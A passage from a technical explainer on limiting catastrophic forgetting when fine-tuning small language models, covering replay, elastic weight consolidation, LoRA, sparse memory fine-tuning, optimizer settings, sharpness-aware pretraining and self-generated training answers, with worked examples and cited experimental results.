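L_new is the average loss on the new examples, L_replay is the average loss on the replayed ones, and the developer chooses the weight λ. If an update makes the model worse on the old data, L_replay rises, and its gradient pushes the model's parameters back.

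In the two-weight model, the starting weights (1, 1) solve task A, but training on task B alone moves them to (0, 1), which no longer solve A. Suppose we replay A with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first step still leads to (0.9, 1), but in the second step A's gradient pushes both weights up, and the model moves to (0.82, 1.01). The second weight, which stays at 1 when we train on B alone, keeps rising until the model reaches (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

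Any positive λ eventually leads to those weights, because they bring both losses to zero. The choice of λ matters more when the model lacks capacity. No pair of weights solves A, B and C together, and replay doesn't add capacity, so if the model learns C while replaying A and B, λ determines how the error is divided among the tasks. With λ = 10, the final output is off by 0.08 on A and 0.83 on C; with λ = 0.1, it is off by 0.48 on A and 0.05 on C.

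### Old text or old probabilities

For language models, the replay loss has two common forms. Next-token replay applies the usual training loss to old text, penalising the model for giving a low probability to the actual next token. KL replay also runs the old text through a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

Suppose that after "The meeting is on", the original model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "Monday", 0.3 to "Tuesday" and 0.2 to "Friday", and the replayed text continues with "Friday". The gradient for each token's score is the model's current probability minus a target. In next-token replay, the target is 1 for "Friday" and 0 for the others, so the gradients are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. The first update therefore raises the probability of "Friday", although the model has not forgotten anything yet. In KL replay,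 the targets are the original probabilities, so the gradients start at zero and grow only if the model's predictions drift from those probabilities.

If the original model wrote the replayed text, the two forms have the same effect on average. "Monday" then comes next in half of such texts, "Tuesday" in 30% and "Friday" in 20%, so the average target equals the original probabilities. More generally, for texts x that the original model generates,

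KL(p_old‖p_new) = E[log p_old(x)] − E[log p_new(x)]

Only the last term depends on the new weights, so minimising the next-token loss on the model's own text also minimises the divergence. But next-token replay is noisier because it uses one sampled token at a time instead of the whole distribution.

KL replay trains a model to match its original outputs, so it preserves the model's mistakes along with its abilities. Mistral, for example, kept most of its failures to refuse harmful requests when trained this way.

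### Text that the model generates itself

Marek, Cho and colleagues compared these methods in *Forgetting in Language Models*. Before each new exercise, they froze a copy of the 2-million-parameter model that learned four simple exercises. To protect the model's earlier skills, they used the copy to generate problems of the earlier kinds, such as 347 + 589 = 936. These problems looked exactly like the original training data. Without them, the model's accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed.

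They also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They used a strong replay weight (λ = 10) and a low learning rate. KL replay caused the least forgetting, and it worked as well with self-generated text as with real pretraining text. Next-token replay did only slightly worse. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much more.

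The largest test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which Meta had trained to answer users' requests. Such a model answers prompts well but may be poor at inventing them, so it is unclear how to collect prompts that cover everything it knows. When Marek and colleagues gave the Llama model only the marker that opens a text in pretraining, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and the beginning of a Python program.

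They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so the researchers substituted data from another model, OLMo 3. KL replay almost eliminated forgetting with either the substitute or the self-generated text. Next-token replay on the substitute text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without any replay.

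The researchers suggest that next-token replay forced the model to learn a second unfamiliar collection of text in addition to Verilog. As in the "Friday" example, next-token replay changes the model's predictions wherever the text differs from what the model expects. KL replay uses the text only to compare the old and new models, so the text does not have to come from the original training data.

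Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) had found a stronger advantage for self-generated text a year earlier, in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems with next-token replay, keeping the number of training steps the same for every mixture. The table gives the average score on four groups of older tests and the score on school mathematics.

| Replayed text | Amount relative to new data | Older tests | Mathematics |
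|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | – | 29.5% | 1.6% |
| None | – | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Real pretraining text | 100% | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| Self-generated | 100% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| Self-generated | 50% | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| Self-generated | 10% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

A small amount of generated text prevented most of the forgetting. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that real pretraining text did worse because it is noisy. But about nine tenths of the gap between real pretraining text and the 50% mixture on the older tests comes from one group of difficult reasoning tasks. On commonsense questions, the two were almost equal, at 46.7% and 47.0%.

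The topic of the self-generated text also matters. Replaying the original model's own answers to the new mathematics questions lowered the mathematics score to 19.7%. The original model could hardly do mathematics, so this replay mixed wrong answers with the right ones.

### Training faster, and what replay costs

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. In tests on 6-million-parameter models, Marek and colleagues found that once the rate was fairly low, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to learn Spanish but did not reduce forgetting any further. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

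A large training step can increase the loss on old data through the curvature of that loss. Replay may help because this increase then contributes to the next gradient, so training can correct it. Without replay, later gradients contain no term for the loss on old data.

Replay requires extra computation. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, note that if a fraction ρ of the steps goes to replay, training on all the new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. Replaying old data in 20% of steps therefore requires 25% more steps.

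Replay can also help a model learn the new task. In models with 150 million parameters, Kotha and Liang found that replaying general web text lowered the loss on the new task as much as training on up to 1.87 times as much new data would. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little or no data of the new kind. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%.

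Replay can reduce how much a model gains from new training if it displaces new examples. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3 4B on medical exam questions with a fixed total of 256 examples. When they replaced 59 of these with older questions that the original model had answered, the largest loss on any of four unrelated tests shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49. These are averages of only two training runs, and the differences are small. If a developer can run the extra training steps, adding replay to the new data is preferable to replacing part of it.

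### Storage and privacy

A replay buffer of text takes up little space. An English token averages about four characters, so 10 million tokens need roughly 40 megabytes without compression, or 8% of the space taken up by a 1-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight. The buffer can often be much smaller, since Bethune and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting with a mixture containing only 1% pretraining data.

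Storing the original model's probabilities for KL replay would take far more space. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so at 2 bytes per probability, each position in the text would need 256 kilobytes and the whole buffer about 2.6 terabytes. Keeping a frozen copy of the model and recalculating the probabilities during training is more practical. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of a model with 1 billion parameters takes 2 gigabytes.

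Generating replay text instead of storing it saves little space and can take a long time. A laptop generating 50 tokens per second would need more than two days to produce 10 million tokens. A server can generate many texts at once, and 1 million tokens may be enough.

Privacy is often a better reason than memory to generate text for replay. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) mentions both among the reasons developers cannot always replay stored examples. Developers who keep a buffer of users' messages have to secure it for as long as they plan further updates, and when a user requests deletion, they have to delete that user's messages from the buffer too. Self-generated replay removes the buffer but not the whole risk, because language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word. The bank could keep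 published news in its buffer and leave out its analysts' private notes.

Developers can also combine old and self-generated data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture that includes part of the original model's published post-training data, plus general examples and written-out reasoning that the model generated before the update.

### Which examples to replay, and when

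The simplest schedule replays random old examples at fixed intervals. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, propose a schedule based on the way people remember material longer if they review it at increasing intervals. Their method gives each old example a memory strength m, which starts at 1 and decays at every step:

m ← m · exp(−h), with h = (α + γφ)/S

Here φ increases with the model's loss on the example, α and γ are constants, and S is the example's stability. Examples with a low m are more likely to be replayed. Replaying one resets m to 1 and normally increases S, so m decays more slowly. For example, if h is 0.1, m falls to 0.37 after ten steps. If S doubles, h drops to 0.05 and m falls only to 0.61 after the same ten steps. The intervals between replay rounds also grow, for example from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 15, while the share of old data in each round falls.

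Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems in turn. Compared with no replay, their replay schedule raised the average final score by 1.9 to 2.4 points, while replay at fixed intervals raised it by 0.5 to 0.7. In a sequence of 11 tasks, the benefit depended on the task. Qwen2.5 7B ended with 62.2% accuracy at sorting news without replay, 76.4% with fixed replay and 78.1% with the new schedule. Most of the benefit on this task, which is similar to the bank's, therefore came from having any replay. On science questions, the scores were 38.5%, 43.2% and 56.9%.

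The schedule added about 5% to training time compared with fixed replay. Larger buffers helped, but with diminishing returns. *MSSR* reports two inconsistent sets of buffer-size results, with 2,048 examples giving 78.9% retention in one and 75.9% in the other. In both, doubling the buffer to 4,096 examples added only about 1 point. At 250 tokens each, 4,096 examples would take up about 4 megabytes. The experiments included no models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

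### When a model generates poor examples

*LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019) was an early test of whether a small model can generate good enough text to protect its own abilities, and it found that generated examples provided most of the benefit of real ones. It trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, to perform five language tasks in turn and to generate examples of them. The model's average score at the end was 51.5% without replay, 74.3% with generated examples equal to 20% of each new task's data, and 76.0% with the same number of real examples.

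The OLMo-1B results are a counterexample, at least for next-token replay, to the view in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) that real examples set a strict upper limit on what generated ones can achieve. But *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning* (2022) reports that some of the examples LAMOL generated did not belong to the task they were supposed to rehearse. According to *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022), language models had difficulty generating examples for summarisation and for judging opinions about one aspect of a product.

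Replayed examples can be useful without being realistic. *Pseudo Rehearsal using non photo-realistic images* (2020) found that unrealistic images could protect an image classifier from forgetting if they were close to the original data and surrounded the boundary between classes. Coverage may therefore matter more than realism, and experiments by Cho and colleagues support this for language models. When Qwen3 4B learned to classify opinions in Chinese, its average accuracy on four unrelated tests fell by 4.3 points. Replaying one older task reduced the loss only to 4.0 points, while replaying four produced a gain of 0.9 points with stored examples and 1.1 with generated ones.

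They also compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters after training on medical questions. With replay of examples the models had generated for four older tasks, they still gave 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% of their previously correct answers on unrelated tests. At every size, replaying all four tasks worked better than replaying two. When each model had to choose two tasks to replay, only the largest chose better than chance, retaining 95.7% of its correct answers compared with 92.9% for a random choice.

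The generator was always the same size as the model trained on its examples, so this experiment does not separate the effect of a weak generator from the effect of training a small model. The smaller models might have forgotten more even with perfect examples. A better test would train copies of one model on examples from generators of different quality.

Cho and colleagues also let the 1.7-billion-parameter model propose additional tasks to rehearse. After training, the model was worse at the medical questions and at all four unrelated tests, and its score on arithmetic word problems fell from 78.3% to 19.5%. Much of that drop may reflect a change in how it wrote its answers, since responses without a readable final answer rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. They ran this experiment only once and made no comparison with the original four tasks, so the result does not show that the proposed tasks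 caused the declines.

Rare knowledge is harder to protect, even with a good generator. If a fact appears in one of every 100,000 texts that a model generates, a sample of 10,000 texts has about a 10% chance of including it. This problem can get worse when developers update a model repeatedly and generate new replay data from the latest version each time. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) cites research in which models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models lost the rare parts of the original distribution. Sanati and colleagues describe how such outputs become less representative of real data.

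Keeping the earlier data can prevent this decline. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) trained a series of small language models on short stories, with each model learning from text that the previous ones had generated. Errors kept growing when the generated text replaced the earlier data, but stayed bounded when it was added instead. The paper trained each model from scratch, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about replay. Still, text takes little storage space, so a developer who plans several updates can keep the first model's generated text, together with any real examples that privacy allows, and add to this collection after each update.

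## Restricting which weights change

Developers can limit how training changes the weights instead of replaying data. They can penalise changes to important weights, restrict the update to a few directions, or train only selected weights. Whoever pretrains the model can also prepare it so that later changes do less harm.

### Penalties on important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It works like a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to the old task. While the network learns a new task B, training minimises

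L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, which comes from the diagonal of a matrix called the Fisher information:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

The average runs over old inputs x and over answers y drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight has a high Fᵢ if a small change to it strongly affects those predictions. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ also approximates the curvature of that loss along weight i, so the penalty estimates how much the update raises the old loss.

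Suppose that changing one weight by d₁ and another by d₂ raises the loss on task A by ½(10d₁² + 0.1d₂²). Their importances are then 10 and 0.1. Both weights start at 1, and the loss on task B is half the squared difference between their sum and 4. The table compares training on B with no penalty, with EWC at λ = 1, and with a penalty of 5.05 on both weights, which is the average of the two importances.

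| Training on B | Final weights | Sum (should be 4) | Rise in loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (2, 2) | 4 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalty | (1.28, 1.28) | 2.57 | 0.41 |
| EWC | (1.02, 2.80) | 3.82 | 0.16 |

EWC leaves the important weight almost unchanged and learns the new task mostly by changing the other one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. An equal penalty on all weights reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in turn, and its error rate grew only modestly.

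van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested the method on a reduced ResNet-18 without pretraining. The network learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 categories in turn, with a separate output layer for each pair. Its average final accuracy was 69.5% with ordinary training and 84.9% with EWC.

EWC stores an importance and an old value for every weight. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that takes another 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, as *Continual Learning* (2020) notes. This model would need 10¹⁸ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

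The importances also take time to calculate. According to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), the computation needed for an exact calculation grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. This is manageable with two categories, but a language model may have more than 100,000 possible next tokens. Van de Ven found that an exact calculation on a few examples worked better than an approximation on all of them. The exact calculation on 500 old examples gave 84.6%, while an approximation that used every example but only its correct label gave 83.3%. Many programs use a shortcut that adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. On handwritten digits, this needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method, so a developer who copies λ from someone else's experiment may get far too little or far too much protection.

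Keeping only the diagonal ignores how weights work together. In the two-weight model from earlier sections, task A requires the weights to add to 2, so lowering one and raising the other by the same amount does not hurt performance on A. But each weight has an importance of 1, so EWC penalises both changes. Training on B with λ = 1 gives the weights (0.5, 1), with an error of 0.5 on both tasks. No value of λ leads to (0, 2), the solution that replay finds.

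Such errors matter more as the number of tasks grows. The penalty is accurate only near the weights where the developer calculated it, and training on each new task can move the network further from them. More weights also become important to some earlier task, which leaves fewer free to change for the next. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that old tasks became harder to preserve under EWC as their number increased.

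The penalties can also give the oldest task too much influence. Suppose a single weight should be 0 for task A and 1 for task B, with an importance of 1 for each. After training on B, EWC sets the weight to 0.5, the best compromise. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep the penalty centred on 0, the weight learned after A, and add one centred on 0.5, the weight learned after B. Together, the two penalties pull the weight towards 0.25, which favours A. A single penalty centred on the latest weights, as in van de Ven's version, avoids this. It also saves memory, because separate penalties, like those in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, require storing another set of weights and importances for each task.

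### Low-rank updates

LoRA adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + γAB

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. B usually starts at zero, so the model's answers are unchanged when training begins.

For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at rank 8, A and B contain 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 values each, or 32,768 in total. Full fine-tuning would train all 4,194,304 values in the matrix, 128 times as many. The same rank restricts smaller matrices less. For a 512 by 512 matrix at rank 8, A and B contain 3.1% as many values as the full matrix, compared with 0.8% for the larger one.

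LoRA's main advantage is that it needs less memory during training. Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes, needs about 16 bytes for every weight it trains: 4 each for the weight, its gradient and two running averages. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights takes at least 112 gigabytes. LoRA takes about 15 if it trains 1% as many weights and stores the frozen ones at 16 bits. For a model with 1 billion weights, the same calculation gives 16 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and about 2.2 for LoRA.

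These figures don't include the intermediate results that training also stores. In practice, LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% with small batches and 15% with larger ones, and slowed training by about 15%.

Low rank limits the directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can change. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, a change along a single direction per matrix hid most of OLMo's old facts. That change is an update of rank 1, so even the lowest rank allows severe forgetting.

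Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, tuning the learning rate for each. After training on 20 billion tokens of program code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 26.3% on a programming test, and the LoRA model, at rank 256, scored 22.4%. On tests of common sense and school science, which measured forgetting, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. On a similar amount of mathematical text, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning (20.3% compared with 29.3%) but retained hardly any more (61.6% compared with 61.3%).

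A fairer comparison is between models that have learned the new material equally well. In that comparison, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning when the new material was code. After training on programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's best programming score and kept more of the model's older abilities. At the more common ranks of 16 and 64, LoRA scored 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. For mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better balance between learning and forgetting.

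A test in *Forgetting in Language Models* contradicts even the general pattern. When a model with 205 million parameters was trained on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The test ran each method only once, all at a learning rate of 0.00001. That rate was probably too low for LoRA, since Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

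This could explain why LoRA learned less, but a low rate normally reduces forgetting. One possible explanation for the forgetting is that each run continued until the model stopped improving on new text, so LoRA may have needed many more steps. The two studies also measured forgetting differently, by loss on pretraining text in the smaller model and by test scores in the larger one. A developer therefore can't assume, without testing, that LoRA will protect a small model from forgetting.

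### One adapter for several tasks

In their sequential study, Paula and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter (the added matrices) of rank 8 on all three tasks in turn. Only about 31 steps per task were enough for Gemma to forget most of what it had learned about central-bank statements.

They also taught the tasks in reverse order, starting with arithmetic. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks and the final KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of prompts. The starting accuracies were calculated from the published results.

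| Model | Accuracy before | After, original order | After, reverse order | Divergence, original / reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.404 | 0.320 | 0.407 | 8.0 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.425 | 0.485 | 0.503 | 3.8 / 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.380 | 0.591 | 0.565 | 3.3 / 3.4 |

Gemma changed the most in both orders, and arithmetic caused the largest increase in divergence for every model, whether it came first or last. Divergence correlated much more strongly with average accuracy in the original order (−0.85) than in the reverse order (−0.29), so it would be hard to choose a fixed divergence threshold for rejecting updates.

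The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it does not show whether LoRA reduced forgetting. Another advantage of LoRA is that a developer who stores the adapter separately can undo a bad update by switching the adapter off, as Paula and colleagues did to obtain the original model's predictions.

The bank could go further and keep a separate adapter for each task. For a 1-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 1% as many parameters takes up 20 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Training a new adapter cannot damage the others, but the software has to know which one to load for each request. The tasks also can't benefit from each other's training, whereas in Qwen, later training slightly improved performance on earlier tasks.

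### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Low-rank updates still change the output of a weight matrix for most inputs. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) describes a method that stores new knowledge in parts of the model that few other inputs use. The method needs a model with a memory layer, which is a large table of slots that each hold a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the keys that best match its input and outputs a weighted sum of their values.

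In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced one ordinary layer with a table of 1 million slots. Each token used 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. Training every slot that the new data used still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also served general purposes, such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore trained only the slots with the highest scores on a measure that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

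score = (share of the batch's lookups that go to the slot) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With N = 1,000, suppose one slot receives 0.5% of the new batch's lookups and appears in 900 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.005 × 0.105, or about 0.0005. A second slot that receives 0.2% of the lookups but appears in four ordinary batches scores 0.002 × 5.3, or about 0.011, so training would change the second slot first.

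The models then learned 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. The table shows how much their scores fell on a separate test of general knowledge.

| Training method | Relative fall in score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods while training only 500 slots per step. It also caused less forgetting when the models learned from Wikipedia articles. LoRA's 71% loss is further evidence that it may protect small models poorly, at least when they learn isolated facts.

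Part of the advantage may come from the model rather than from the choice of slots. The table's values alone add about 1 billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits and give the model much more capacity. The memory model also scored higher before fine-tuning. But the choice of slots mattered too. When Lin and colleagues chose slots only by how often the new data used them, the model learned about as much and forgot more.

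Sparse fine-tuning also used plain gradient descent, while the other methods used a version of Adam, which worked better for them. When every method used the same version of Adam, the sparse method still forgot less. The bigger obstacle for most developers is that they can't apply sparse fine-tuning to an ordinary pretrained model, because the memory layer has to be part of the model during pretraining.

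### Words missing from the new data

Another selective method works on ordinary models. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in language models to the output embeddings, the rows of weights that give each token its score. Let h be the model's internal summary of the text so far, and wₜ the row for token t. The token's score is h·wₜ, and the gradient of the loss for that row is

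(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh if it is not

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to t. Suppose a developer trains an English model on Korean text. The token for an English word such as "harvest" is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its score down a little. Because pₜ is tiny, the gradient is tiny too, and under plain gradient descent the row would hardly move.

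Adam greatly enlarges such steps. It divides a running average m of the gradient by the square root of a running average v of its square:

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

If the gradient is always g, the size of the step is η|g|/(|g| + ε). With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a gradient of only 10⁻⁷ produces 91% of a full step η. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces that to 0.1%, while a gradient of 10⁻³ still produces 91%. A higher ε therefore slows the rows of absent tokens much more than the weights that learn from the new text.

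To find out where forgetting occurs, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time while models learned Korean. In five settings, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the rise in loss on old text, without reducing how much Korean the models learned. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, freezing 110 million of these weights, about a fifth of the model, removed 51% of the forgetting, while freezing the same number in the body of the network removed only 12%. Output embeddings are therefore an important source of forgetting, but about half or more comes from elsewhere.

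In some cases, raising ε for the output embeddings worked better than freezing them. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, again without reducing learning. The settings covered models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The method needs no old data and no extra memory, because it changes only one number in the optimizer. Combining it with replay removed 80% of the forgetting in the Qwen model.

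The exception was the smallest model, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, when trained at the learning rate where it learned the most Korean. Its loss on old text rose by 3.1, and a higher ε made this worse. At a thirtieth of that rate, the higher ε reduced forgetting by 74%. In another comparison, with a 410-million-parameter model, the reduction varied from 5% to 47% across six runs and averaged 31%.

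A developer can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculated what share of the old text consisted of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematical text, 56% when it was program code and 63% when it was Korean. Loss on the old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66, respectively. The order was the same in the two other models they tested, but the measure did not predict how much different models would forget.

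A higher ε helps less when the new data use much the same vocabulary as the old. It removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting when models learned to follow ordinary English instructions, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. It might therefore help little if the bank trains its assistant on English news, but more if the bank teaches it Korean.

LoRA's protection against forgetting also depends on whether the output embeddings are trained. LoRA often leaves them frozen, and when Han and colleagues trained them alongside the adapter, forgetting increased 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another. A higher ε prevented the 23-fold increase. Some of LoRA's protection may therefore come from freezing the output embeddings rather than from low rank.

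The higher ε has to be used from the start of training. Editing the changed rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of the lost performance.

### Preparing a model during pretraining

A small update does less harm if the old loss is less curved. The methods described so far act on the update. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* instead tries to make the loss less curved before any fine-tuning begins. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which replaces the usual pretraining objective with

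min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ]

This method resembles adversarial training, but the change δ applies to the model's weights instead of its inputs. Each training step moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

Suppose training could end at either a sharp minimum, with a loss of 3.00 and a greatest curvature of 100, or a flat one, with a loss of 3.05 and a greatest curvature of 10. Ordinary training favors the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. SAM favors the flat one because it minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. With ρ = 0.05, that loss is 3.00 + ½ · 100 · 0.05², or 3.125, for the sharp minimum and about 3.06 for the flat one. If fine-tuning later moves the weights by 0.1 in the most curved direction, the loss rises to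 3.50 from the sharp minimum but only to 3.10 from the flat one.

The experiments used models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. The 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on program code. Fine-tuning raised its loss on old text by about 0.5 with ordinary pretraining and 0.1 with SAM, although both versions learned the code equally well. SAM helped least when the models were fine-tuned on general instructions, probably because these resembled the pretraining text.

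SAM helped more as pretraining got longer, so it may suit heavily pretrained small models especially well. It also helped when models pretrained with and without SAM had the same pretraining loss, so the benefit did not come merely from slowing pretraining. Fine-tuning with EWC balanced learning and forgetting better when the model had been pretrained with SAM.

SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because each step requires two gradients. Using it only near the end keeps much of the benefit. A version of OLMo 2 1B that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens continued for another 50 billion, either with SAM or in the usual way. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its performance on older tests than the other version. It also lost 40% less when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the same preparation can help with both compression and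 later updates.

A simpler option is to shorten the period at the end of pretraining when the learning rate falls. In the 60-million-parameter models, lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting after fine-tuning on code. This requires nothing extra, but like SAM it depends on the company that pretrains the model. The bank starts from a finished model, so it would have to choose one whose developers had done this or pay for billions of tokens of further pretraining.

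## Training on answers close to the model's own

Besides using replay or restricting the weights, developers can reduce forgetting by replacing the new training answers with equally correct ones that the model is more likely to produce. Training on less probable answers changes the model more. A large enough model can write the replacements itself, but a small one may need help from a larger model.

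### Why wording matters

Suppose the bank is teaching its assistant to recognise statements that favour higher interest rates. The assistant would write "The statement favours higher rates", but the training answer, written by an analyst, is "A hike is on the cards". The gradient for a correct token's score is the token's probability minus 1, so a token with a probability of 0.9 has a gradient of −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a gradient of −0.99. Training on the analyst's less probable wording therefore changes the model's weights a lot, mostly to teach it a figure of speech.

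The same applies to whole answers. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.4 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another correct answer and 0.5 to a wrong one. Let p be this distribution and S the set of correct answers. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S)

Here p(S) is the total probability of the correct answers, 0.5, and p(·|S) is the original distribution without the wrong answer, rescaled to add up to 1. The last term is the same for every q, so the smallest change keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, 0.8 and 0.2, and gives a divergence of 0.69. If the model learns to give only the less probable correct answer, the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove in *RL's Razor* that a developer can make this smallest change by sampling answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones.

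Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, tested whether larger changes in a model's outputs go with more forgetting. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 3B on 23 datasets, most of them mathematical, using 2.5 million tokens of answers from each. They then measured each copy's KL divergence from the original model and its average change in score on five tests of other abilities. The rank correlation between the two measures, which compares only the order of the datasets, was −0.85, so the datasets that changed the model's outputs most usually damaged its other abilities most.

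These datasets differed in subject and difficulty as well, so Koh and colleagues also trained Qwen on three kinds of answer to problems from a single mathematics collection: the full reasoning of R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek; R1's final solution without the reasoning; and Qwen's own solution, checked for correctness. The closer the answers were to what Qwen would have written, the better it did afterwards at both mathematics and programming. After training on its own solutions, it improved at mathematics and kept its programming ability. The answers differed in length and detail as well as wording, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording.

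### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from people or other models. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model answers each question itself, and a program or another model scores the answers. The two losses are

L_supervised = −E[log π(y|x)], with answers y from the dataset

L_reinforcement = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with answers y from the model itself

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for question x. The advantage A is positive for answers that score better than usual and negative for those that score worse. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model gives a group of answers to each question, and A is an answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, for example, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

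In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. The supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry came from R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that best combined learning the new task with keeping older abilities. Scores on tests of older abilities hardly changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

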